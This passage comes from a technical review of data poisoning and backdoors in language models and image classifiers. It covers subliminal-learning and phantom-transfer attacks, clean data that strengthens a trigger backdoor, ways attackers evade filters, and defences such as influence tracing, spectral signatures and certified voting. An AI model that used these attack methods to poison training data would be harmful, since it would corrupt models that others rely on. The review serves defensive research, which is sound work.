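The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. This makes it possible, but not certain, that the student acquires the trait. If the two networks start from unrelated parameters, the argument fails because the teacher's shift has no corresponding meaning in the student.

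Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, similarly think the instruction changes the teacher's numbers through accidental connections in its parameters, and that a student can decode these changes only if it has the same connections. To test this, they added random noise to the parameters and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if the numbers carried meaningful associations with the animal.

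The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing each large parameter matrix and learning a correction made from two thin ones. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. Transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only about 13% when the prompt was empty. Before training, it mentioned them in 9%.

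Nief and colleagues may be generalising too far when they call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, because they couldn't check how OpenAI fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect. They also saw no transmission in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe got preference rates of almost 100% in a model of that series, using three times as many examples and different settings. Either way, an attacker using number lists would have to know which model the victim starts from and guess much about the training.

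### Subliminal learning as a poisoning attack

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) replaced the numbers with ordinary instructions and answers. They told a teacher model to feel positively about a person, country or religion and to answer the Alpaca prompts concisely. They then removed every example that mentioned the subject or that a language model flagged as favouring it, leaving answers that looked merely short.

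Students fine-tuned on these answers often named the subject when asked for their favourite politician, country or religion, even when the teacher came from a different model family. Students trained on clean data almost never did. The table shows how often two OpenAI models named each subject after three treatments of the poisoned data. The judge in the second treatment was given the subject and an explanation of how the attack worked.

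| Student and subject | 10% removed at random | Filtered by informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
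| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the examples and hardly helped. Paraphrasing at least halved the attack's success in four of the eight cases, though Draganov and colleagues also describe its effect as marginal.

The mechanism probably differs from the one in the number experiments, since it needs no shared starting point. Draganov and colleagues suspect that the answers contain faint patterns of wording that many models associate with the subject. Some of the pro-British examples that the judge removed fit this idea, such as a party list that included "bin liners". The attack was also stronger with open-ended prompts, which allow more variation in the teacher's wording.

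The attack's greatest practical limit is the amount of poison it needs. In the main experiments, the biased teacher generated all the examples. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean ones, success depended on the poisoning rate, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A supplier of ready-made training data could carry out such an attack, but someone who contributes a few examples to a large dataset could expect little effect.

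In a backdoored version, mentions of one politician made the model favour a religion. Half of that version's 50,000 training examples were poisoned. Asking the models simple questions about their favourite things exposed the version without a backdoor in every test, but it also raised suspicion about an unpoisoned model 30% of the time. The questions were much less effective at exposing the backdoor.

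### When clean data make the poison stronger

Adding clean data can make a poisoning attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for prompts that contained a certain user name. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, which the same teacher wrote for other users without the instruction, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts with that name and to none of the others. Without the clean lists, training longer had no effect, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

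The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Adding 500 mislabelled digits with a small patch to the training data made an image classifier misread 9.8% of patched digits from other classes. Adding 9,000 clean digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. A simple version has one weight $a$ for the task and one weight $v$ for the trigger. The task is visible throughout the prompt, so let its feature have the value 3 and the trigger's the value 1. The $n_p$ poisons contain both and show the trait (1), while the $n_c$ clean examples contain only the task and don't show it (0). Training minimises

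$$n_p(3a+v-1)^2 + n_c(3a)^2 + \lambda(a^2+v^2)$$

and the solution for the trigger is

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\lambda}{n_p} + \dfrac{9\lambda}{9n_c+\lambda}}$$

On an unrelated question with the trigger, the model shows the trait with strength $v$. The table uses $\lambda = 100$.

| Poisons | Clean examples | Trigger weight $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.52 |
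| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.09 |

With poisons alone, the model links the trait mostly to the task, because that requires smaller weights. Clean examples of the same task rule this out, so only the trigger can explain the trait. Clarke and colleagues also found that the attack still needs a minimum number of poisons, which is consistent with the last row. The model doesn't explain every result, since a Gemma student learned the German backdoor from poisons alone when given 100,000 of them.

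The same model explains the different result in *Phantom Transfer*. Without a trigger and with a negligible penalty, the fitted strength of the trait is $3a = n_p/(n_p+n_c)$, which is the poisoning rate. Clean examples then counteract the poisons instead of helping the model tell them apart.

A developer who tests a suspicious dataset on its own can therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the dataset is mixed with similar clean data. This effect also complicates *inoculation prompting*, a safety method where the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour during training, so that the model won't show it without that instruction. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at tasks, all with such an instruction. When they added clean examples under a normal prompt, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7% to 15.7% with the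 instruction present, and stayed about the same under the normal prompt.

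## Can influence functions trace the poison after training?

Influence functions can help a developer find poisons after training, but the developer usually has to know at least one output that the poisons changed. If the poisons created a backdoor with an unknown trigger, the developer has no such output to start from. Uncorrected influence scores also tend to mix the poisons in with clean examples. With corrected scores, researchers have found most of the poisons in several attacks on classifiers, but the evidence for language models is weaker.

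### From a wrong output back to the data

Koh and Liang's attack starts from a target and calculates how to change a training example. A defender can use the same formula to trace a wrong output back to the training data. Given an input $x_t$ and the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$ that the model gave it, the defender scores every training example $z$ by its influence on that output. A high score means $z$ supports the wrong output. The defender then inspects or removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains. This could work because a few hundred poisons in a large dataset can change a prediction only if they affect it much more than typical clean examples do.

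One difficulty is that many poisons can contribute to the same wrong output. Each influence score estimates the effect of removing one training example, but if 100 poisons train the model to make the same error, removing one leaves 99 that still cause it.

The other difficulty is that networks usually learn the poisons well, so the poisons' losses and gradients are small by the end of training. In the small backdoor model, a poison with a final score of +3 pulls on the parameters with a strength of 0.05. A clean example that the model gets wrong with a score of −5 pulls with a strength of 0.99, about 20 times as much. Ambiguous or mislabelled clean examples can therefore rank above the poisons even if they have little to do with the target.

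### Dividing by the gradient's length

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, demonstrated the problem using an attack that should have been easy to trace. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. These networks always classified new zeros as aeroplanes, while networks trained without the zeros classified them almost at random, so the 150 images were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four influence methods tested reliably put zeros among the five most influential examples, and the original influence functions put frogs at the top.

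The loss on the zeros was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore divided each gradient by its length, which they call *renormalised influence*. Their best version, GAS, also drops the Hessian and adds up the results from parameters $\theta_t$ saved at several points in training:

$$\text{GAS}(z) = \sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b} \cdot \frac{\nabla L(z,\theta_t)^\top\, \nabla L\big((x_t, y_{\text{adv}}),\theta_t\big)}{\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\rVert \; \lVert\nabla L\big((x_t, y_{\text{adv}}),\theta_t\big)\rVert}$$

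Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the batch size. The fraction is the cosine that gradient matching increases for the poisons as a group. It depends on the direction of an example's gradient, not on how badly the network fits the example. Using several checkpoints from training also helps, because the poisons must have moved the network towards the target at some stage, even if their gradients are tiny at the end.

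They tested GAS on four published attacks. They scored the examples, removed those with unusually high scores, retrained, and repeated the process until the network classified the chosen target correctly.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in an image classifier | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
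| Targeted attack on a sentiment classifier | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Convex polytope attack on an image classifier | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The procedure runs until the attack on the chosen target fails, so the success rate on that target always fell to zero. The effect on other triggered inputs is more informative. Starting from one misclassified recording, the procedure lowered the speech backdoor's success rate on all triggered recordings from 100% to 4.7%. The image backdoor's success rate fell from 90.5% to 11.9%.

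Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried to find the target. An attacked input should have a cluster of training examples with exceptionally high influence scores, while an ordinary input has many weak influences and few strong ones. Ranking inputs by this pattern identified the targets almost perfectly in three of the attacks. In the convex polytope attack, the target usually ranked first. The defender therefore doesn't need to start from a known bad output, but still has to include the attacked input among those checked.

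The method can fail if there are very few poisons, or so many, perhaps 10% of the data, that they no longer stand out. An attacker can also try to make the poisons look less influential. When Hammoudeh and Lowd added this aim to the convex polytope attack, ranking quality fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect. However, the simulated attacker could only approximate GAS, and this was the only attack they adapted by changing how it computes the poisons.

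### Changing the input and looking again

A single influence score can be high for many reasons, so *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures how the score changes when the defender alters the misclassified input. The defender blurs, rotates or recolours the input, pairs it with a random label, and recomputes every training example's influence with EK-FAC, the approximation that Infusion also uses. The poisons support one particular wrong label on one kind of input, so their influence fell after every such change. The influence of clean examples changed in no consistent way. Δ-Influence flags an example if its score drops sharply under nearly all the changes.

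They compared this with plain EK-FAC and with TRAK, a faster attribution method. As *Concept-TRAK* (2025) explains, TRAK uses a random projection to compress each gradient into far fewer numbers, which a developer can store and reuse across queries. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons among 50,000 training images. The numbers of flagged images are approximate and are calculated from the reported precision, the share of flagged images that were poisons.

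| Attack | TRAK: poisons found | Images flagged | EK-FAC: poisons found | Images flagged | Δ-Influence: poisons found | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and false labels (BadNets) | 94% | 25,000 | 67% | 12,000 | 99% | 2,800 |
| Faint pattern over the whole image, false labels | 71% | 25,000 | 100% | 17,000 | 100% | 3,800 |
| Gradient matching | 50% | 25,000 | 17% | 11,000 | 19% | 2,900 |

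EK-FAC found every poison with the faint pattern, but only by flagging a third of the training set. Against gradient matching, TRAK did no better than chance, flagging half the images to find half the poisons. EK-FAC did slightly worse than chance. Δ-Influence also flagged mostly clean images, but far fewer of them.

Li and colleagues then retrained the networks without the flagged images. When Δ-Influence did the flagging, the attack success rate fell below 5% for all three attacks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. EK-FAC achieved this in three of the six cases, and none of the remaining methods did better than EK-FAC.

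Surprisingly, finding 19% of the gradient-matching poisons was enough to stop the attack. Removing the other 81% instead left it fully effective, so Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of these poisons matter. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the second set contained only poisons, while the flagged set also contained more than 2,800 clean images. Removing those may have helped correct the prediction on the single target.

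More known bad outputs make the search more precise. In a test on larger photographs with a BadNets patch, the share of flagged images that were poisons rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five. An attack on a single photograph provides only one misclassified image to search from. Starting from a known poison instead of a misclassified input was unreliable, and on CIFAR-10 it left the gradient-matching attack fully effective.

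### Biased instructions in a language model

For language models, computing time matters more. LESS, a method designed for them, compares gradients by cosine similarity at several saved checkpoints and averages the results, much as GAS does. It uses LoRA fine-tuning to save computation. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time such methods take grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

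Panda and colleagues were concerned that influence scores change from one training run to the next. In a small digit classifier, changing the order of two training images was enough to alter a score substantially. Their method, f-INE, therefore treats influence as a statistical test. Suppose an observer sees how a model behaves on the bad output and has to guess whether a certain example was in its training data. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the rates of the two kinds of wrong guess, the example's influence is

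$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the observer can only guess, both error rates are 50% and $\mu$ is 0. If both are 5%, $\mu$ is about 3.3. To avoid training hundreds of models, f-INE estimates these rates within one run. At each checkpoint it compares the gradient on the bad output with the gradients of two batches, one containing the suspected example and one without it. An example that matters a lot at only a few checkpoints can then stand out, although its average similarity, which LESS uses, is unremarkable.

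To test this, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden to a clean fine-tuning set for Llama-3.1-8B. They used 100 checkpoints to score the training examples against ten questions on which the tuned model showed the bias. The top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained over 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. A developer who read only that top 20% would still miss up to 20 of the 50 biased instructions.

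Simply searching the data for Biden's name might have worked better. The defender in this test already knows that the bias concerns him, and the biased instructions printed in the paper mention him by name. The search would have found those, along with any unbiased texts about him. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which simple word matching rivalled or beat influence methods at tracing facts to their sources. Poisons that never mention their subject, like those in *Phantom Transfer*, would be a harder and more useful test.

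### Starting from a suspected kind of harm

A developer may suspect a general fault, such as toxic answers, without having a particular output to trace. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) studied this problem in nine models fine-tuned to summarise documents. Their poisons had no trigger and taught the models to reverse the sentiment of a text, insert toxic language, change facts or portray groups of people unfairly.

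The researchers measured each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents and kept the 20% with the largest effect in either direction. Automatic detectors then checked these examples for the four kinds of harm. With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% contained between 71% and 86% of the poisons, depending on the model and the attack. The paper reports that the whole procedure found 84–94% of the poisons, but this can't be right if the detectors only examine the top 20%, because they can't find poisons that the first step discarded. When the poisons were spread evenly across high, medium and low influence, the reported share fell from 90% to 74%.

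To repair a model, Thota and Nilizadeh adjusted its parameters to raise the loss on the detected poisons. This removed the bad behaviour in about 85% of cases, and they describe it as four to six times more efficient than retraining. But in their own timings, the repair took 14 minutes, compared with 18 for retraining without the poisons, which removed the behaviour completely. Both methods also require the influence calculation, which took another 14 minutes, or about three hours for the larger models.

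Concept Influence replaces the bad output with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait, such as "evil" or flattery. It estimates which training examples would push the model in that direction. Kowal and colleagues tested it on four fine-tuning sets, including bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the unwanted trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. But half of each dataset was harmful, so these tests don't show whether the method can find a few poisoned examples among many clean ones.

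Kowal and colleagues also derived two approximations that need no gradients. The faster one, Vector Filter, measures only how strongly a training example activates the trait. The other, Projection Difference, subtracts the activation produced by the model's own answer to the same prompt, since an example teaches little if the model already answers that way. The table shows the time for 1,000 examples and an estimate for a million, assuming time grows in proportion.

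| Method | 1,000 examples | One million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 13 days |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 14 days |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 16 hours |

In many of the tests, the approximations worked about as well as ordinary influence functions. A developer could use an approximation to narrow down a large dataset, then apply a slower method to what remains.

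### What the defender needs

All of these methods need the training data, so someone who downloads a model without its data can't use them. They also need enough computing power to process every example, and GAS, LESS and f-INE need parameters saved during training. The experiments on large language models traced only fine-tuning data, not a pretraining corpus.

The defender also needs a bad output or a specific suspicion, and a backdoor with an unknown trigger provides neither. In the small backdoor model, the poisons act through the trigger's weight $v$, which has no effect on the loss of an ordinary input, so comparing that input's gradient with a poison's multiplies the poison's $v$ component by zero, however large it is. The poison may still score highly, but only because of its other features.

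Searching for attacked inputs doesn't solve this problem if none of the inputs contains the trigger. Testing for a trait doesn't solve it either, unless the model also shows the trait without the trigger. The developer has to find an input that contains the trigger through stress testing, or wait until the backdoor is used and someone notices the result. A record of that input is enough to start tracing the poison, even if nobody can tell which part of the input is the trigger. Until then, the developer has to rely on defences that don't need a known bad output, such as filters.

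## How well do filters, training methods and proofs of robustness protect a model?

Filters can remove almost all the poisoned examples in a simple backdoor attack, but they often miss those designed to resemble clean data. Changes to the training method weaken many attacks but sometimes make the model much less accurate. Proofs of robustness also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, but so far they hold only for very few poisoned examples or for simple models. None of these defences reliably protects a language model trained on web text.

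### Spectral signatures

After a simple backdoor attack, the poisoned class contains two groups of images. A class labelled "bird", for example, may contain real birds and also aeroplanes with a trigger. The pixels of ordinary photographs vary too much for the groups to stand apart. But a network that has learned the backdoor amplifies the trigger in its internal features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this amplification to find the poisons:

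1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisons.
2. For each label, compute the features $\phi(x_i)$ of every example in a late layer and subtract their average $\bar\phi$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these features vary most.
4. Give each example the score $\big((\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)^\top v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected.
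6. Train a new network on the rest.

To see why this works, let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisons in the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the average features of the two groups. The covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary, is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variation only along the line between the two groups. If it is large enough, $v$ points roughly along that line and the poisons get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups almost completely if $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6s^2/\varepsilon$, where $s^2$ is the largest variance within either group in any direction. This guarantee requires the groups to be 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and 35 apart when 0.5% is.

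Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, with triggers as small as a single pixel. The backdoors worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered images. One round of filtering usually left fewer than ten poisoned images, and the retrained networks misclassified triggered images about as rarely as a clean network did. Even when 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, the backdoor's success rate fell from 74% to 2%.

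The defender doesn't know which class is poisoned, so must filter all of them. If the defender expects at most 250 poisons, the filter removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, 3,750 in total, nearly all of them clean. Accuracy on ordinary images still stayed at about 92–93%.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also trained a network on the suspect data. They recorded the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example, grouped them by label and reduced them to ten dimensions. They then split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and then moves the centres, repeating both steps until the centres settle.

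K-means splits even a clean class into two clusters, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test was to train another network without the suspicious cluster and have it classify the excluded images. In one experiment, the poisons were nines with a trigger, labelled as zeros. The new network classified 90% of the excluded images as nines and 1% as zeros. When the class was clean, it classified 96% of the excluded images as zeros.

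Tests that take less compute measure the relative size of the clusters or how clearly they separate. The separation test can fail, as it did when a class of warning signs got the same score, 0.09, with and without poisons.

Activation clustering identified nearly every poisoned example among handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, while clustering the raw pixels of the digits was only 59% accurate. In these tests, however, at least 10% of the data in each attacked class was poisoned, a share that an attacker on the web would rarely control.

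### How attackers avoid these filters

Both filters depend on the poisons forming a distinct group in the network's features, but poisons with hidden triggers don't have to form one. Saha and colleagues ran spectral signatures on classes of 800 images that contained 100 of their poisons. They specified which class to examine, and the filter flagged 135 images per class, but for most pairs of classes it found no poisons.

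Activation clustering also has trouble with subtle visible triggers. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), it fails on a single-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) demonstrated attacks that suppress the separation between poisoned and clean features and still succeed at a high rate. These attacks require no control over training.

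Networks trained on clean data can also have weaknesses that resemble backdoors, where adding a certain pattern to almost any image makes the network misclassify it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that activation clustering's separation score could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that included images with such patterns.

Neither method carries over easily to pretraining, because web text has no class labels and poisons make up a much smaller share of the data. In the largest pretraining backdoor experiment, the 250 poisoned documents were 0.00016% of the training data. At that rate, the guarantee for spectral signatures would require a gap of about 1,900 standard deviations between the mean representations of clean and poisoned examples.

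### What pretraining filters catch

Filters for web text mostly measure form rather than content, so they catch poisons that look strange. *Winter Soldier* computed texts to teach a model something the texts themselves don't contain. In its experiments, a standard quality classifier rated every one of these poisons as low quality.

Poisoned examples are harder to filter out when they are fluent. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) tested a filter that discards fine-tuning examples with high perplexity. The biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for harmless ones, so a strict filter would have discarded more harmless answers than biased ones.

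In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected code from Poison Fountain, a public poisoning campaign by opponents of AI. They found invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples. A public pipeline for filtering code kept 93.6% of them and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, so it barely distinguished between the two.

They also tested crawler tarpits, programs that trap a crawler by generating an endless series of linked pages. The filters kept only 16.4% of the text on these pages, but 91.9% when the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph.

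Some of this material has already reached public datasets. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that ran such tools, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a dataset for pretraining language models. These amounts are tiny and don't show that any model became worse.

Developers could check content as well as form, for instance by running code or comparing claims with reliable sources. This takes more work than measuring punctuation, and a false claim about an obscure subject may have no reliable source to contradict it.

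### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A developer who can't find the poisons can still try to limit their effect during training. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016 to protect the privacy of training data, limits the effect of every example. If $g_i$ is the gradient on example $i$ and $B$ is the batch size, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big) + \text{noise}\Big]$$

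Clipping shortens any gradient longer than $C$. Random noise with a standard deviation proportional to $C$ in every parameter hides what remains of any single example's effect.

Differential privacy also limits poisoning. In its simplest form, adding one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\kappa}$, where a smaller $\kappa$ means stronger privacy. Adding $k$ poisoned examples can multiply it by at most $e^{k\kappa}$. Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and a network trained on clean data has a 1% chance of misclassifying the target. One poisoned example can raise this chance to at most 2.7%, and three can raise it to at most about 20%. With five, the limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no protection.

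DP-SGD reduces accuracy so much because its noise affects every parameter. In a network with 10 million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of $C$ in each parameter forms a vector of length about $3{,}160\,C$, while the clipped gradients from a batch of 500 examples add up to at most $500\,C$. Averaging over many steps helps, but the network still learns less from the clean data as well as the poisoned data. When Geiping and colleagues used DP-SGD against gradient matching, enough noise to stop the attack also reduced accuracy substantially.

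Clipping gradients without adding noise reduces accuracy less than doing both, but it also gives weaker protection. It blocks poisons with unusually large gradients, whereas gradient matching depends mainly on the gradient's direction. An attacker can also add more poisons.

### Mixing images and dropping isolated ones

Strong data augmentation requires less computation. Mixup blends two training images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by area. If a rectangle containing the trigger covers a quarter of a dog photograph, the new label is 75% dog and 25% the attacker's class, even though the trigger is fully visible. This makes the trigger a much less reliable clue to the label.

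Borgnia and colleagues (2020) found in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* that CutMix greatly weakened a backdoor attack and raised accuracy on clean images by 9%. CutMix also helped against attackers who adapted to it, whereas ordinary crops and flips did little against gradient matching once the attacker adapted to them.

EPIC, a method from *Not All Poisons Are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), removes examples during training. A poison's gradient has to move away from those of its own class to match the target's, so EPIC periodically groups the examples of each class by gradient and drops those that end up alone. Yang and colleagues argue that only some poisons get close enough to the target to work, and that these are the isolated ones. This agrees with the Δ-Influence experiments, where removing a fifth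 of the gradient-matching poisons was enough to stop the attack.

EPIC greatly lowered the success rates of gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope. It also lowers accuracy somewhat, perhaps mostly on rare kinds of input, because unusual clean images can be isolated too. An attacker could try to place several poisons close together so that none is isolated, which is how Koh, Steinhardt and Liang evaded nearest-neighbour filters. Backdoor poisons that share a trigger may form such a group without extra effort.

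### A limit on the average loss

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated an approximate limit on the damage that any indiscriminate attack could do to a model trained on filtered data.

The defender discards every point outside a permitted region $F$ and trains a linear classifier on the rest. Let there be $n$ clean examples and $\varepsilon n$ poisons, all inside $F$. For any parameters $\theta$, define

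$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in D} L(z,\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{z \in F} L(z,\theta)$$

$U(\theta)$ adds the average loss on the clean data to the loss the poison would cause if every poisoned point sat at the worst permitted position. The victim's training minimises the combined loss on clean and poisoned data, so the trained model's combined loss can't exceed the combined loss at any other $\theta$, which is at most $U(\theta)$. The trained model's loss on the clean data alone is no higher. A single $\theta$ with a small $U(\theta)$ therefore limits the damage from every permitted attack.

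Steinhardt and colleagues searched for such a $\theta$ by repeatedly finding the worst permitted point and updating the model on it. The points they found also formed an attack, which they could compare with the limit.

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" (2017) first assumes an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class. Even with poisons equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified error was at most 7% on the digits 1 and 7 and 10% on the dog and fish images from the 2017 influence attack. None of the attacks tested raised the actual error above 4%. On film reviews, however, poisons equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have tens of thousands of word features, many of them irrelevant, which give an attacker more ways to make poisons that the filter accepts.

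When the filter instead estimated the centres from the poisoned data, an attacker who added 30% poison could move the centres and raise the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. Both datasets were still safe at 5% poison or less.

The limit applies to average loss, so it doesn't rule out attacks on single images, like those of Koh and Liang, which hardly change the average error. The calculation also assumes that the filter discards little important clean data and that performance on the training data carries over to new data. It must start from a clean dataset, so it is better suited to testing a planned defence than to certifying a deployed model. It is invalid for neural networks because their loss isn't convex and an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

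### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a separate guarantee for each prediction and works for any kind of model, including neural networks. The developer splits the training data into $k$ parts that don't overlap. A fixed function assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding one example can't move the others. The developer then trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every input.

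Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 140 for "dog", 100 for "cat" and 10 for other classes. An added poison enters only one part and can affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from dog to cat, which narrows the gap of 40 by two. After 19 poisons the result is at least 121 to 119 for dog. A 20th poison could produce a tie, and cat would win if the tie-breaking rule favoured it. The prediction is therefore certain to withstand 19 poisons, whatever they contain. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the prediction withstands at least

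$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since the old version disappears from one part and the new version may appear in another. The same vote therefore covers only nine altered images, which matters for the many clean-label attacks that alter existing images.

The guarantee also covers training data that already contain poisons. With up to 19 of them, a vote of 140 to 100 proves that the clean data would have produced the same answer. The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to compute the certificate. The answer may still be wrong, because the certificate only rules out those poisons as the cause.

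*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such certificates cover backdoor attacks as well as attacks on unaltered inputs, provided the trigger wouldn't fool the models if they were trained without poison.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10. Its last column gives the number of added or removed images for which at least half of the test predictions were both correct and certified.

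| Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

An ordinary network trained on all the images reaches about 95% accuracy. Adding more models can certify predictions against more changes, but each model learns from fewer images and the votes become less decisive. With 1,000 models, fewer than half of the predictions were correct. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from small samples, and there 1,200 models reached 95.9% accuracy and certified at least half of the predictions against 448 changes.

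These numbers are minimums, so the vote may withstand more poisons than the guaranteed number. But nine is far below the 500 poisons used in the stronger clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained better certificates by using each example to train several models, in a carefully chosen pattern. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is true, both versions are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. Improving the voting method itself may therefore not gain much more.

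### Why language models can't easily use these certificates

Certificates of this kind guarantee robustness up to a certain number of poisoned examples, rather than a certain fraction of the training data. The number is the right measure for pretraining backdoors, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant one in corpora of very different sizes. In principle, a developer could certify a model against 250 poisoned documents however large the corpus is.

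The guarantee would require at least 501 models, all giving the same answer. If a developer split the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model in those experiments into 501 parts, each would contain about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters, so the developer would have 501 very weak models instead of one capable one. Training larger models on each part would take far more compute, and each would still lack most of the knowledge in the corpus. All 501 models would also have to process every question.

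Voting is also awkward for text, because two models can give the same answer in different words. The models would have to vote on each token in turn, and the guarantee would have to hold for every token in the answer.

This defence may be better suited to fine-tuning. In a variant that protects only against false labels, Levine and Feizi trained one feature extractor on all the CIFAR-10 images without labels, then trained 1,000 small classifiers on separate sets of labels. The vote was 89% accurate, and at least half of the predictions were guaranteed to withstand 392 false labels. A developer who trusted a pretrained language model could similarly fine-tune many copies on separate parts of the data. But the guarantee would not cover poisons in the pretraining data, just as the guarantee for the image version holds only if the images themselves are clean.

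### Searching a finished model for a backdoor
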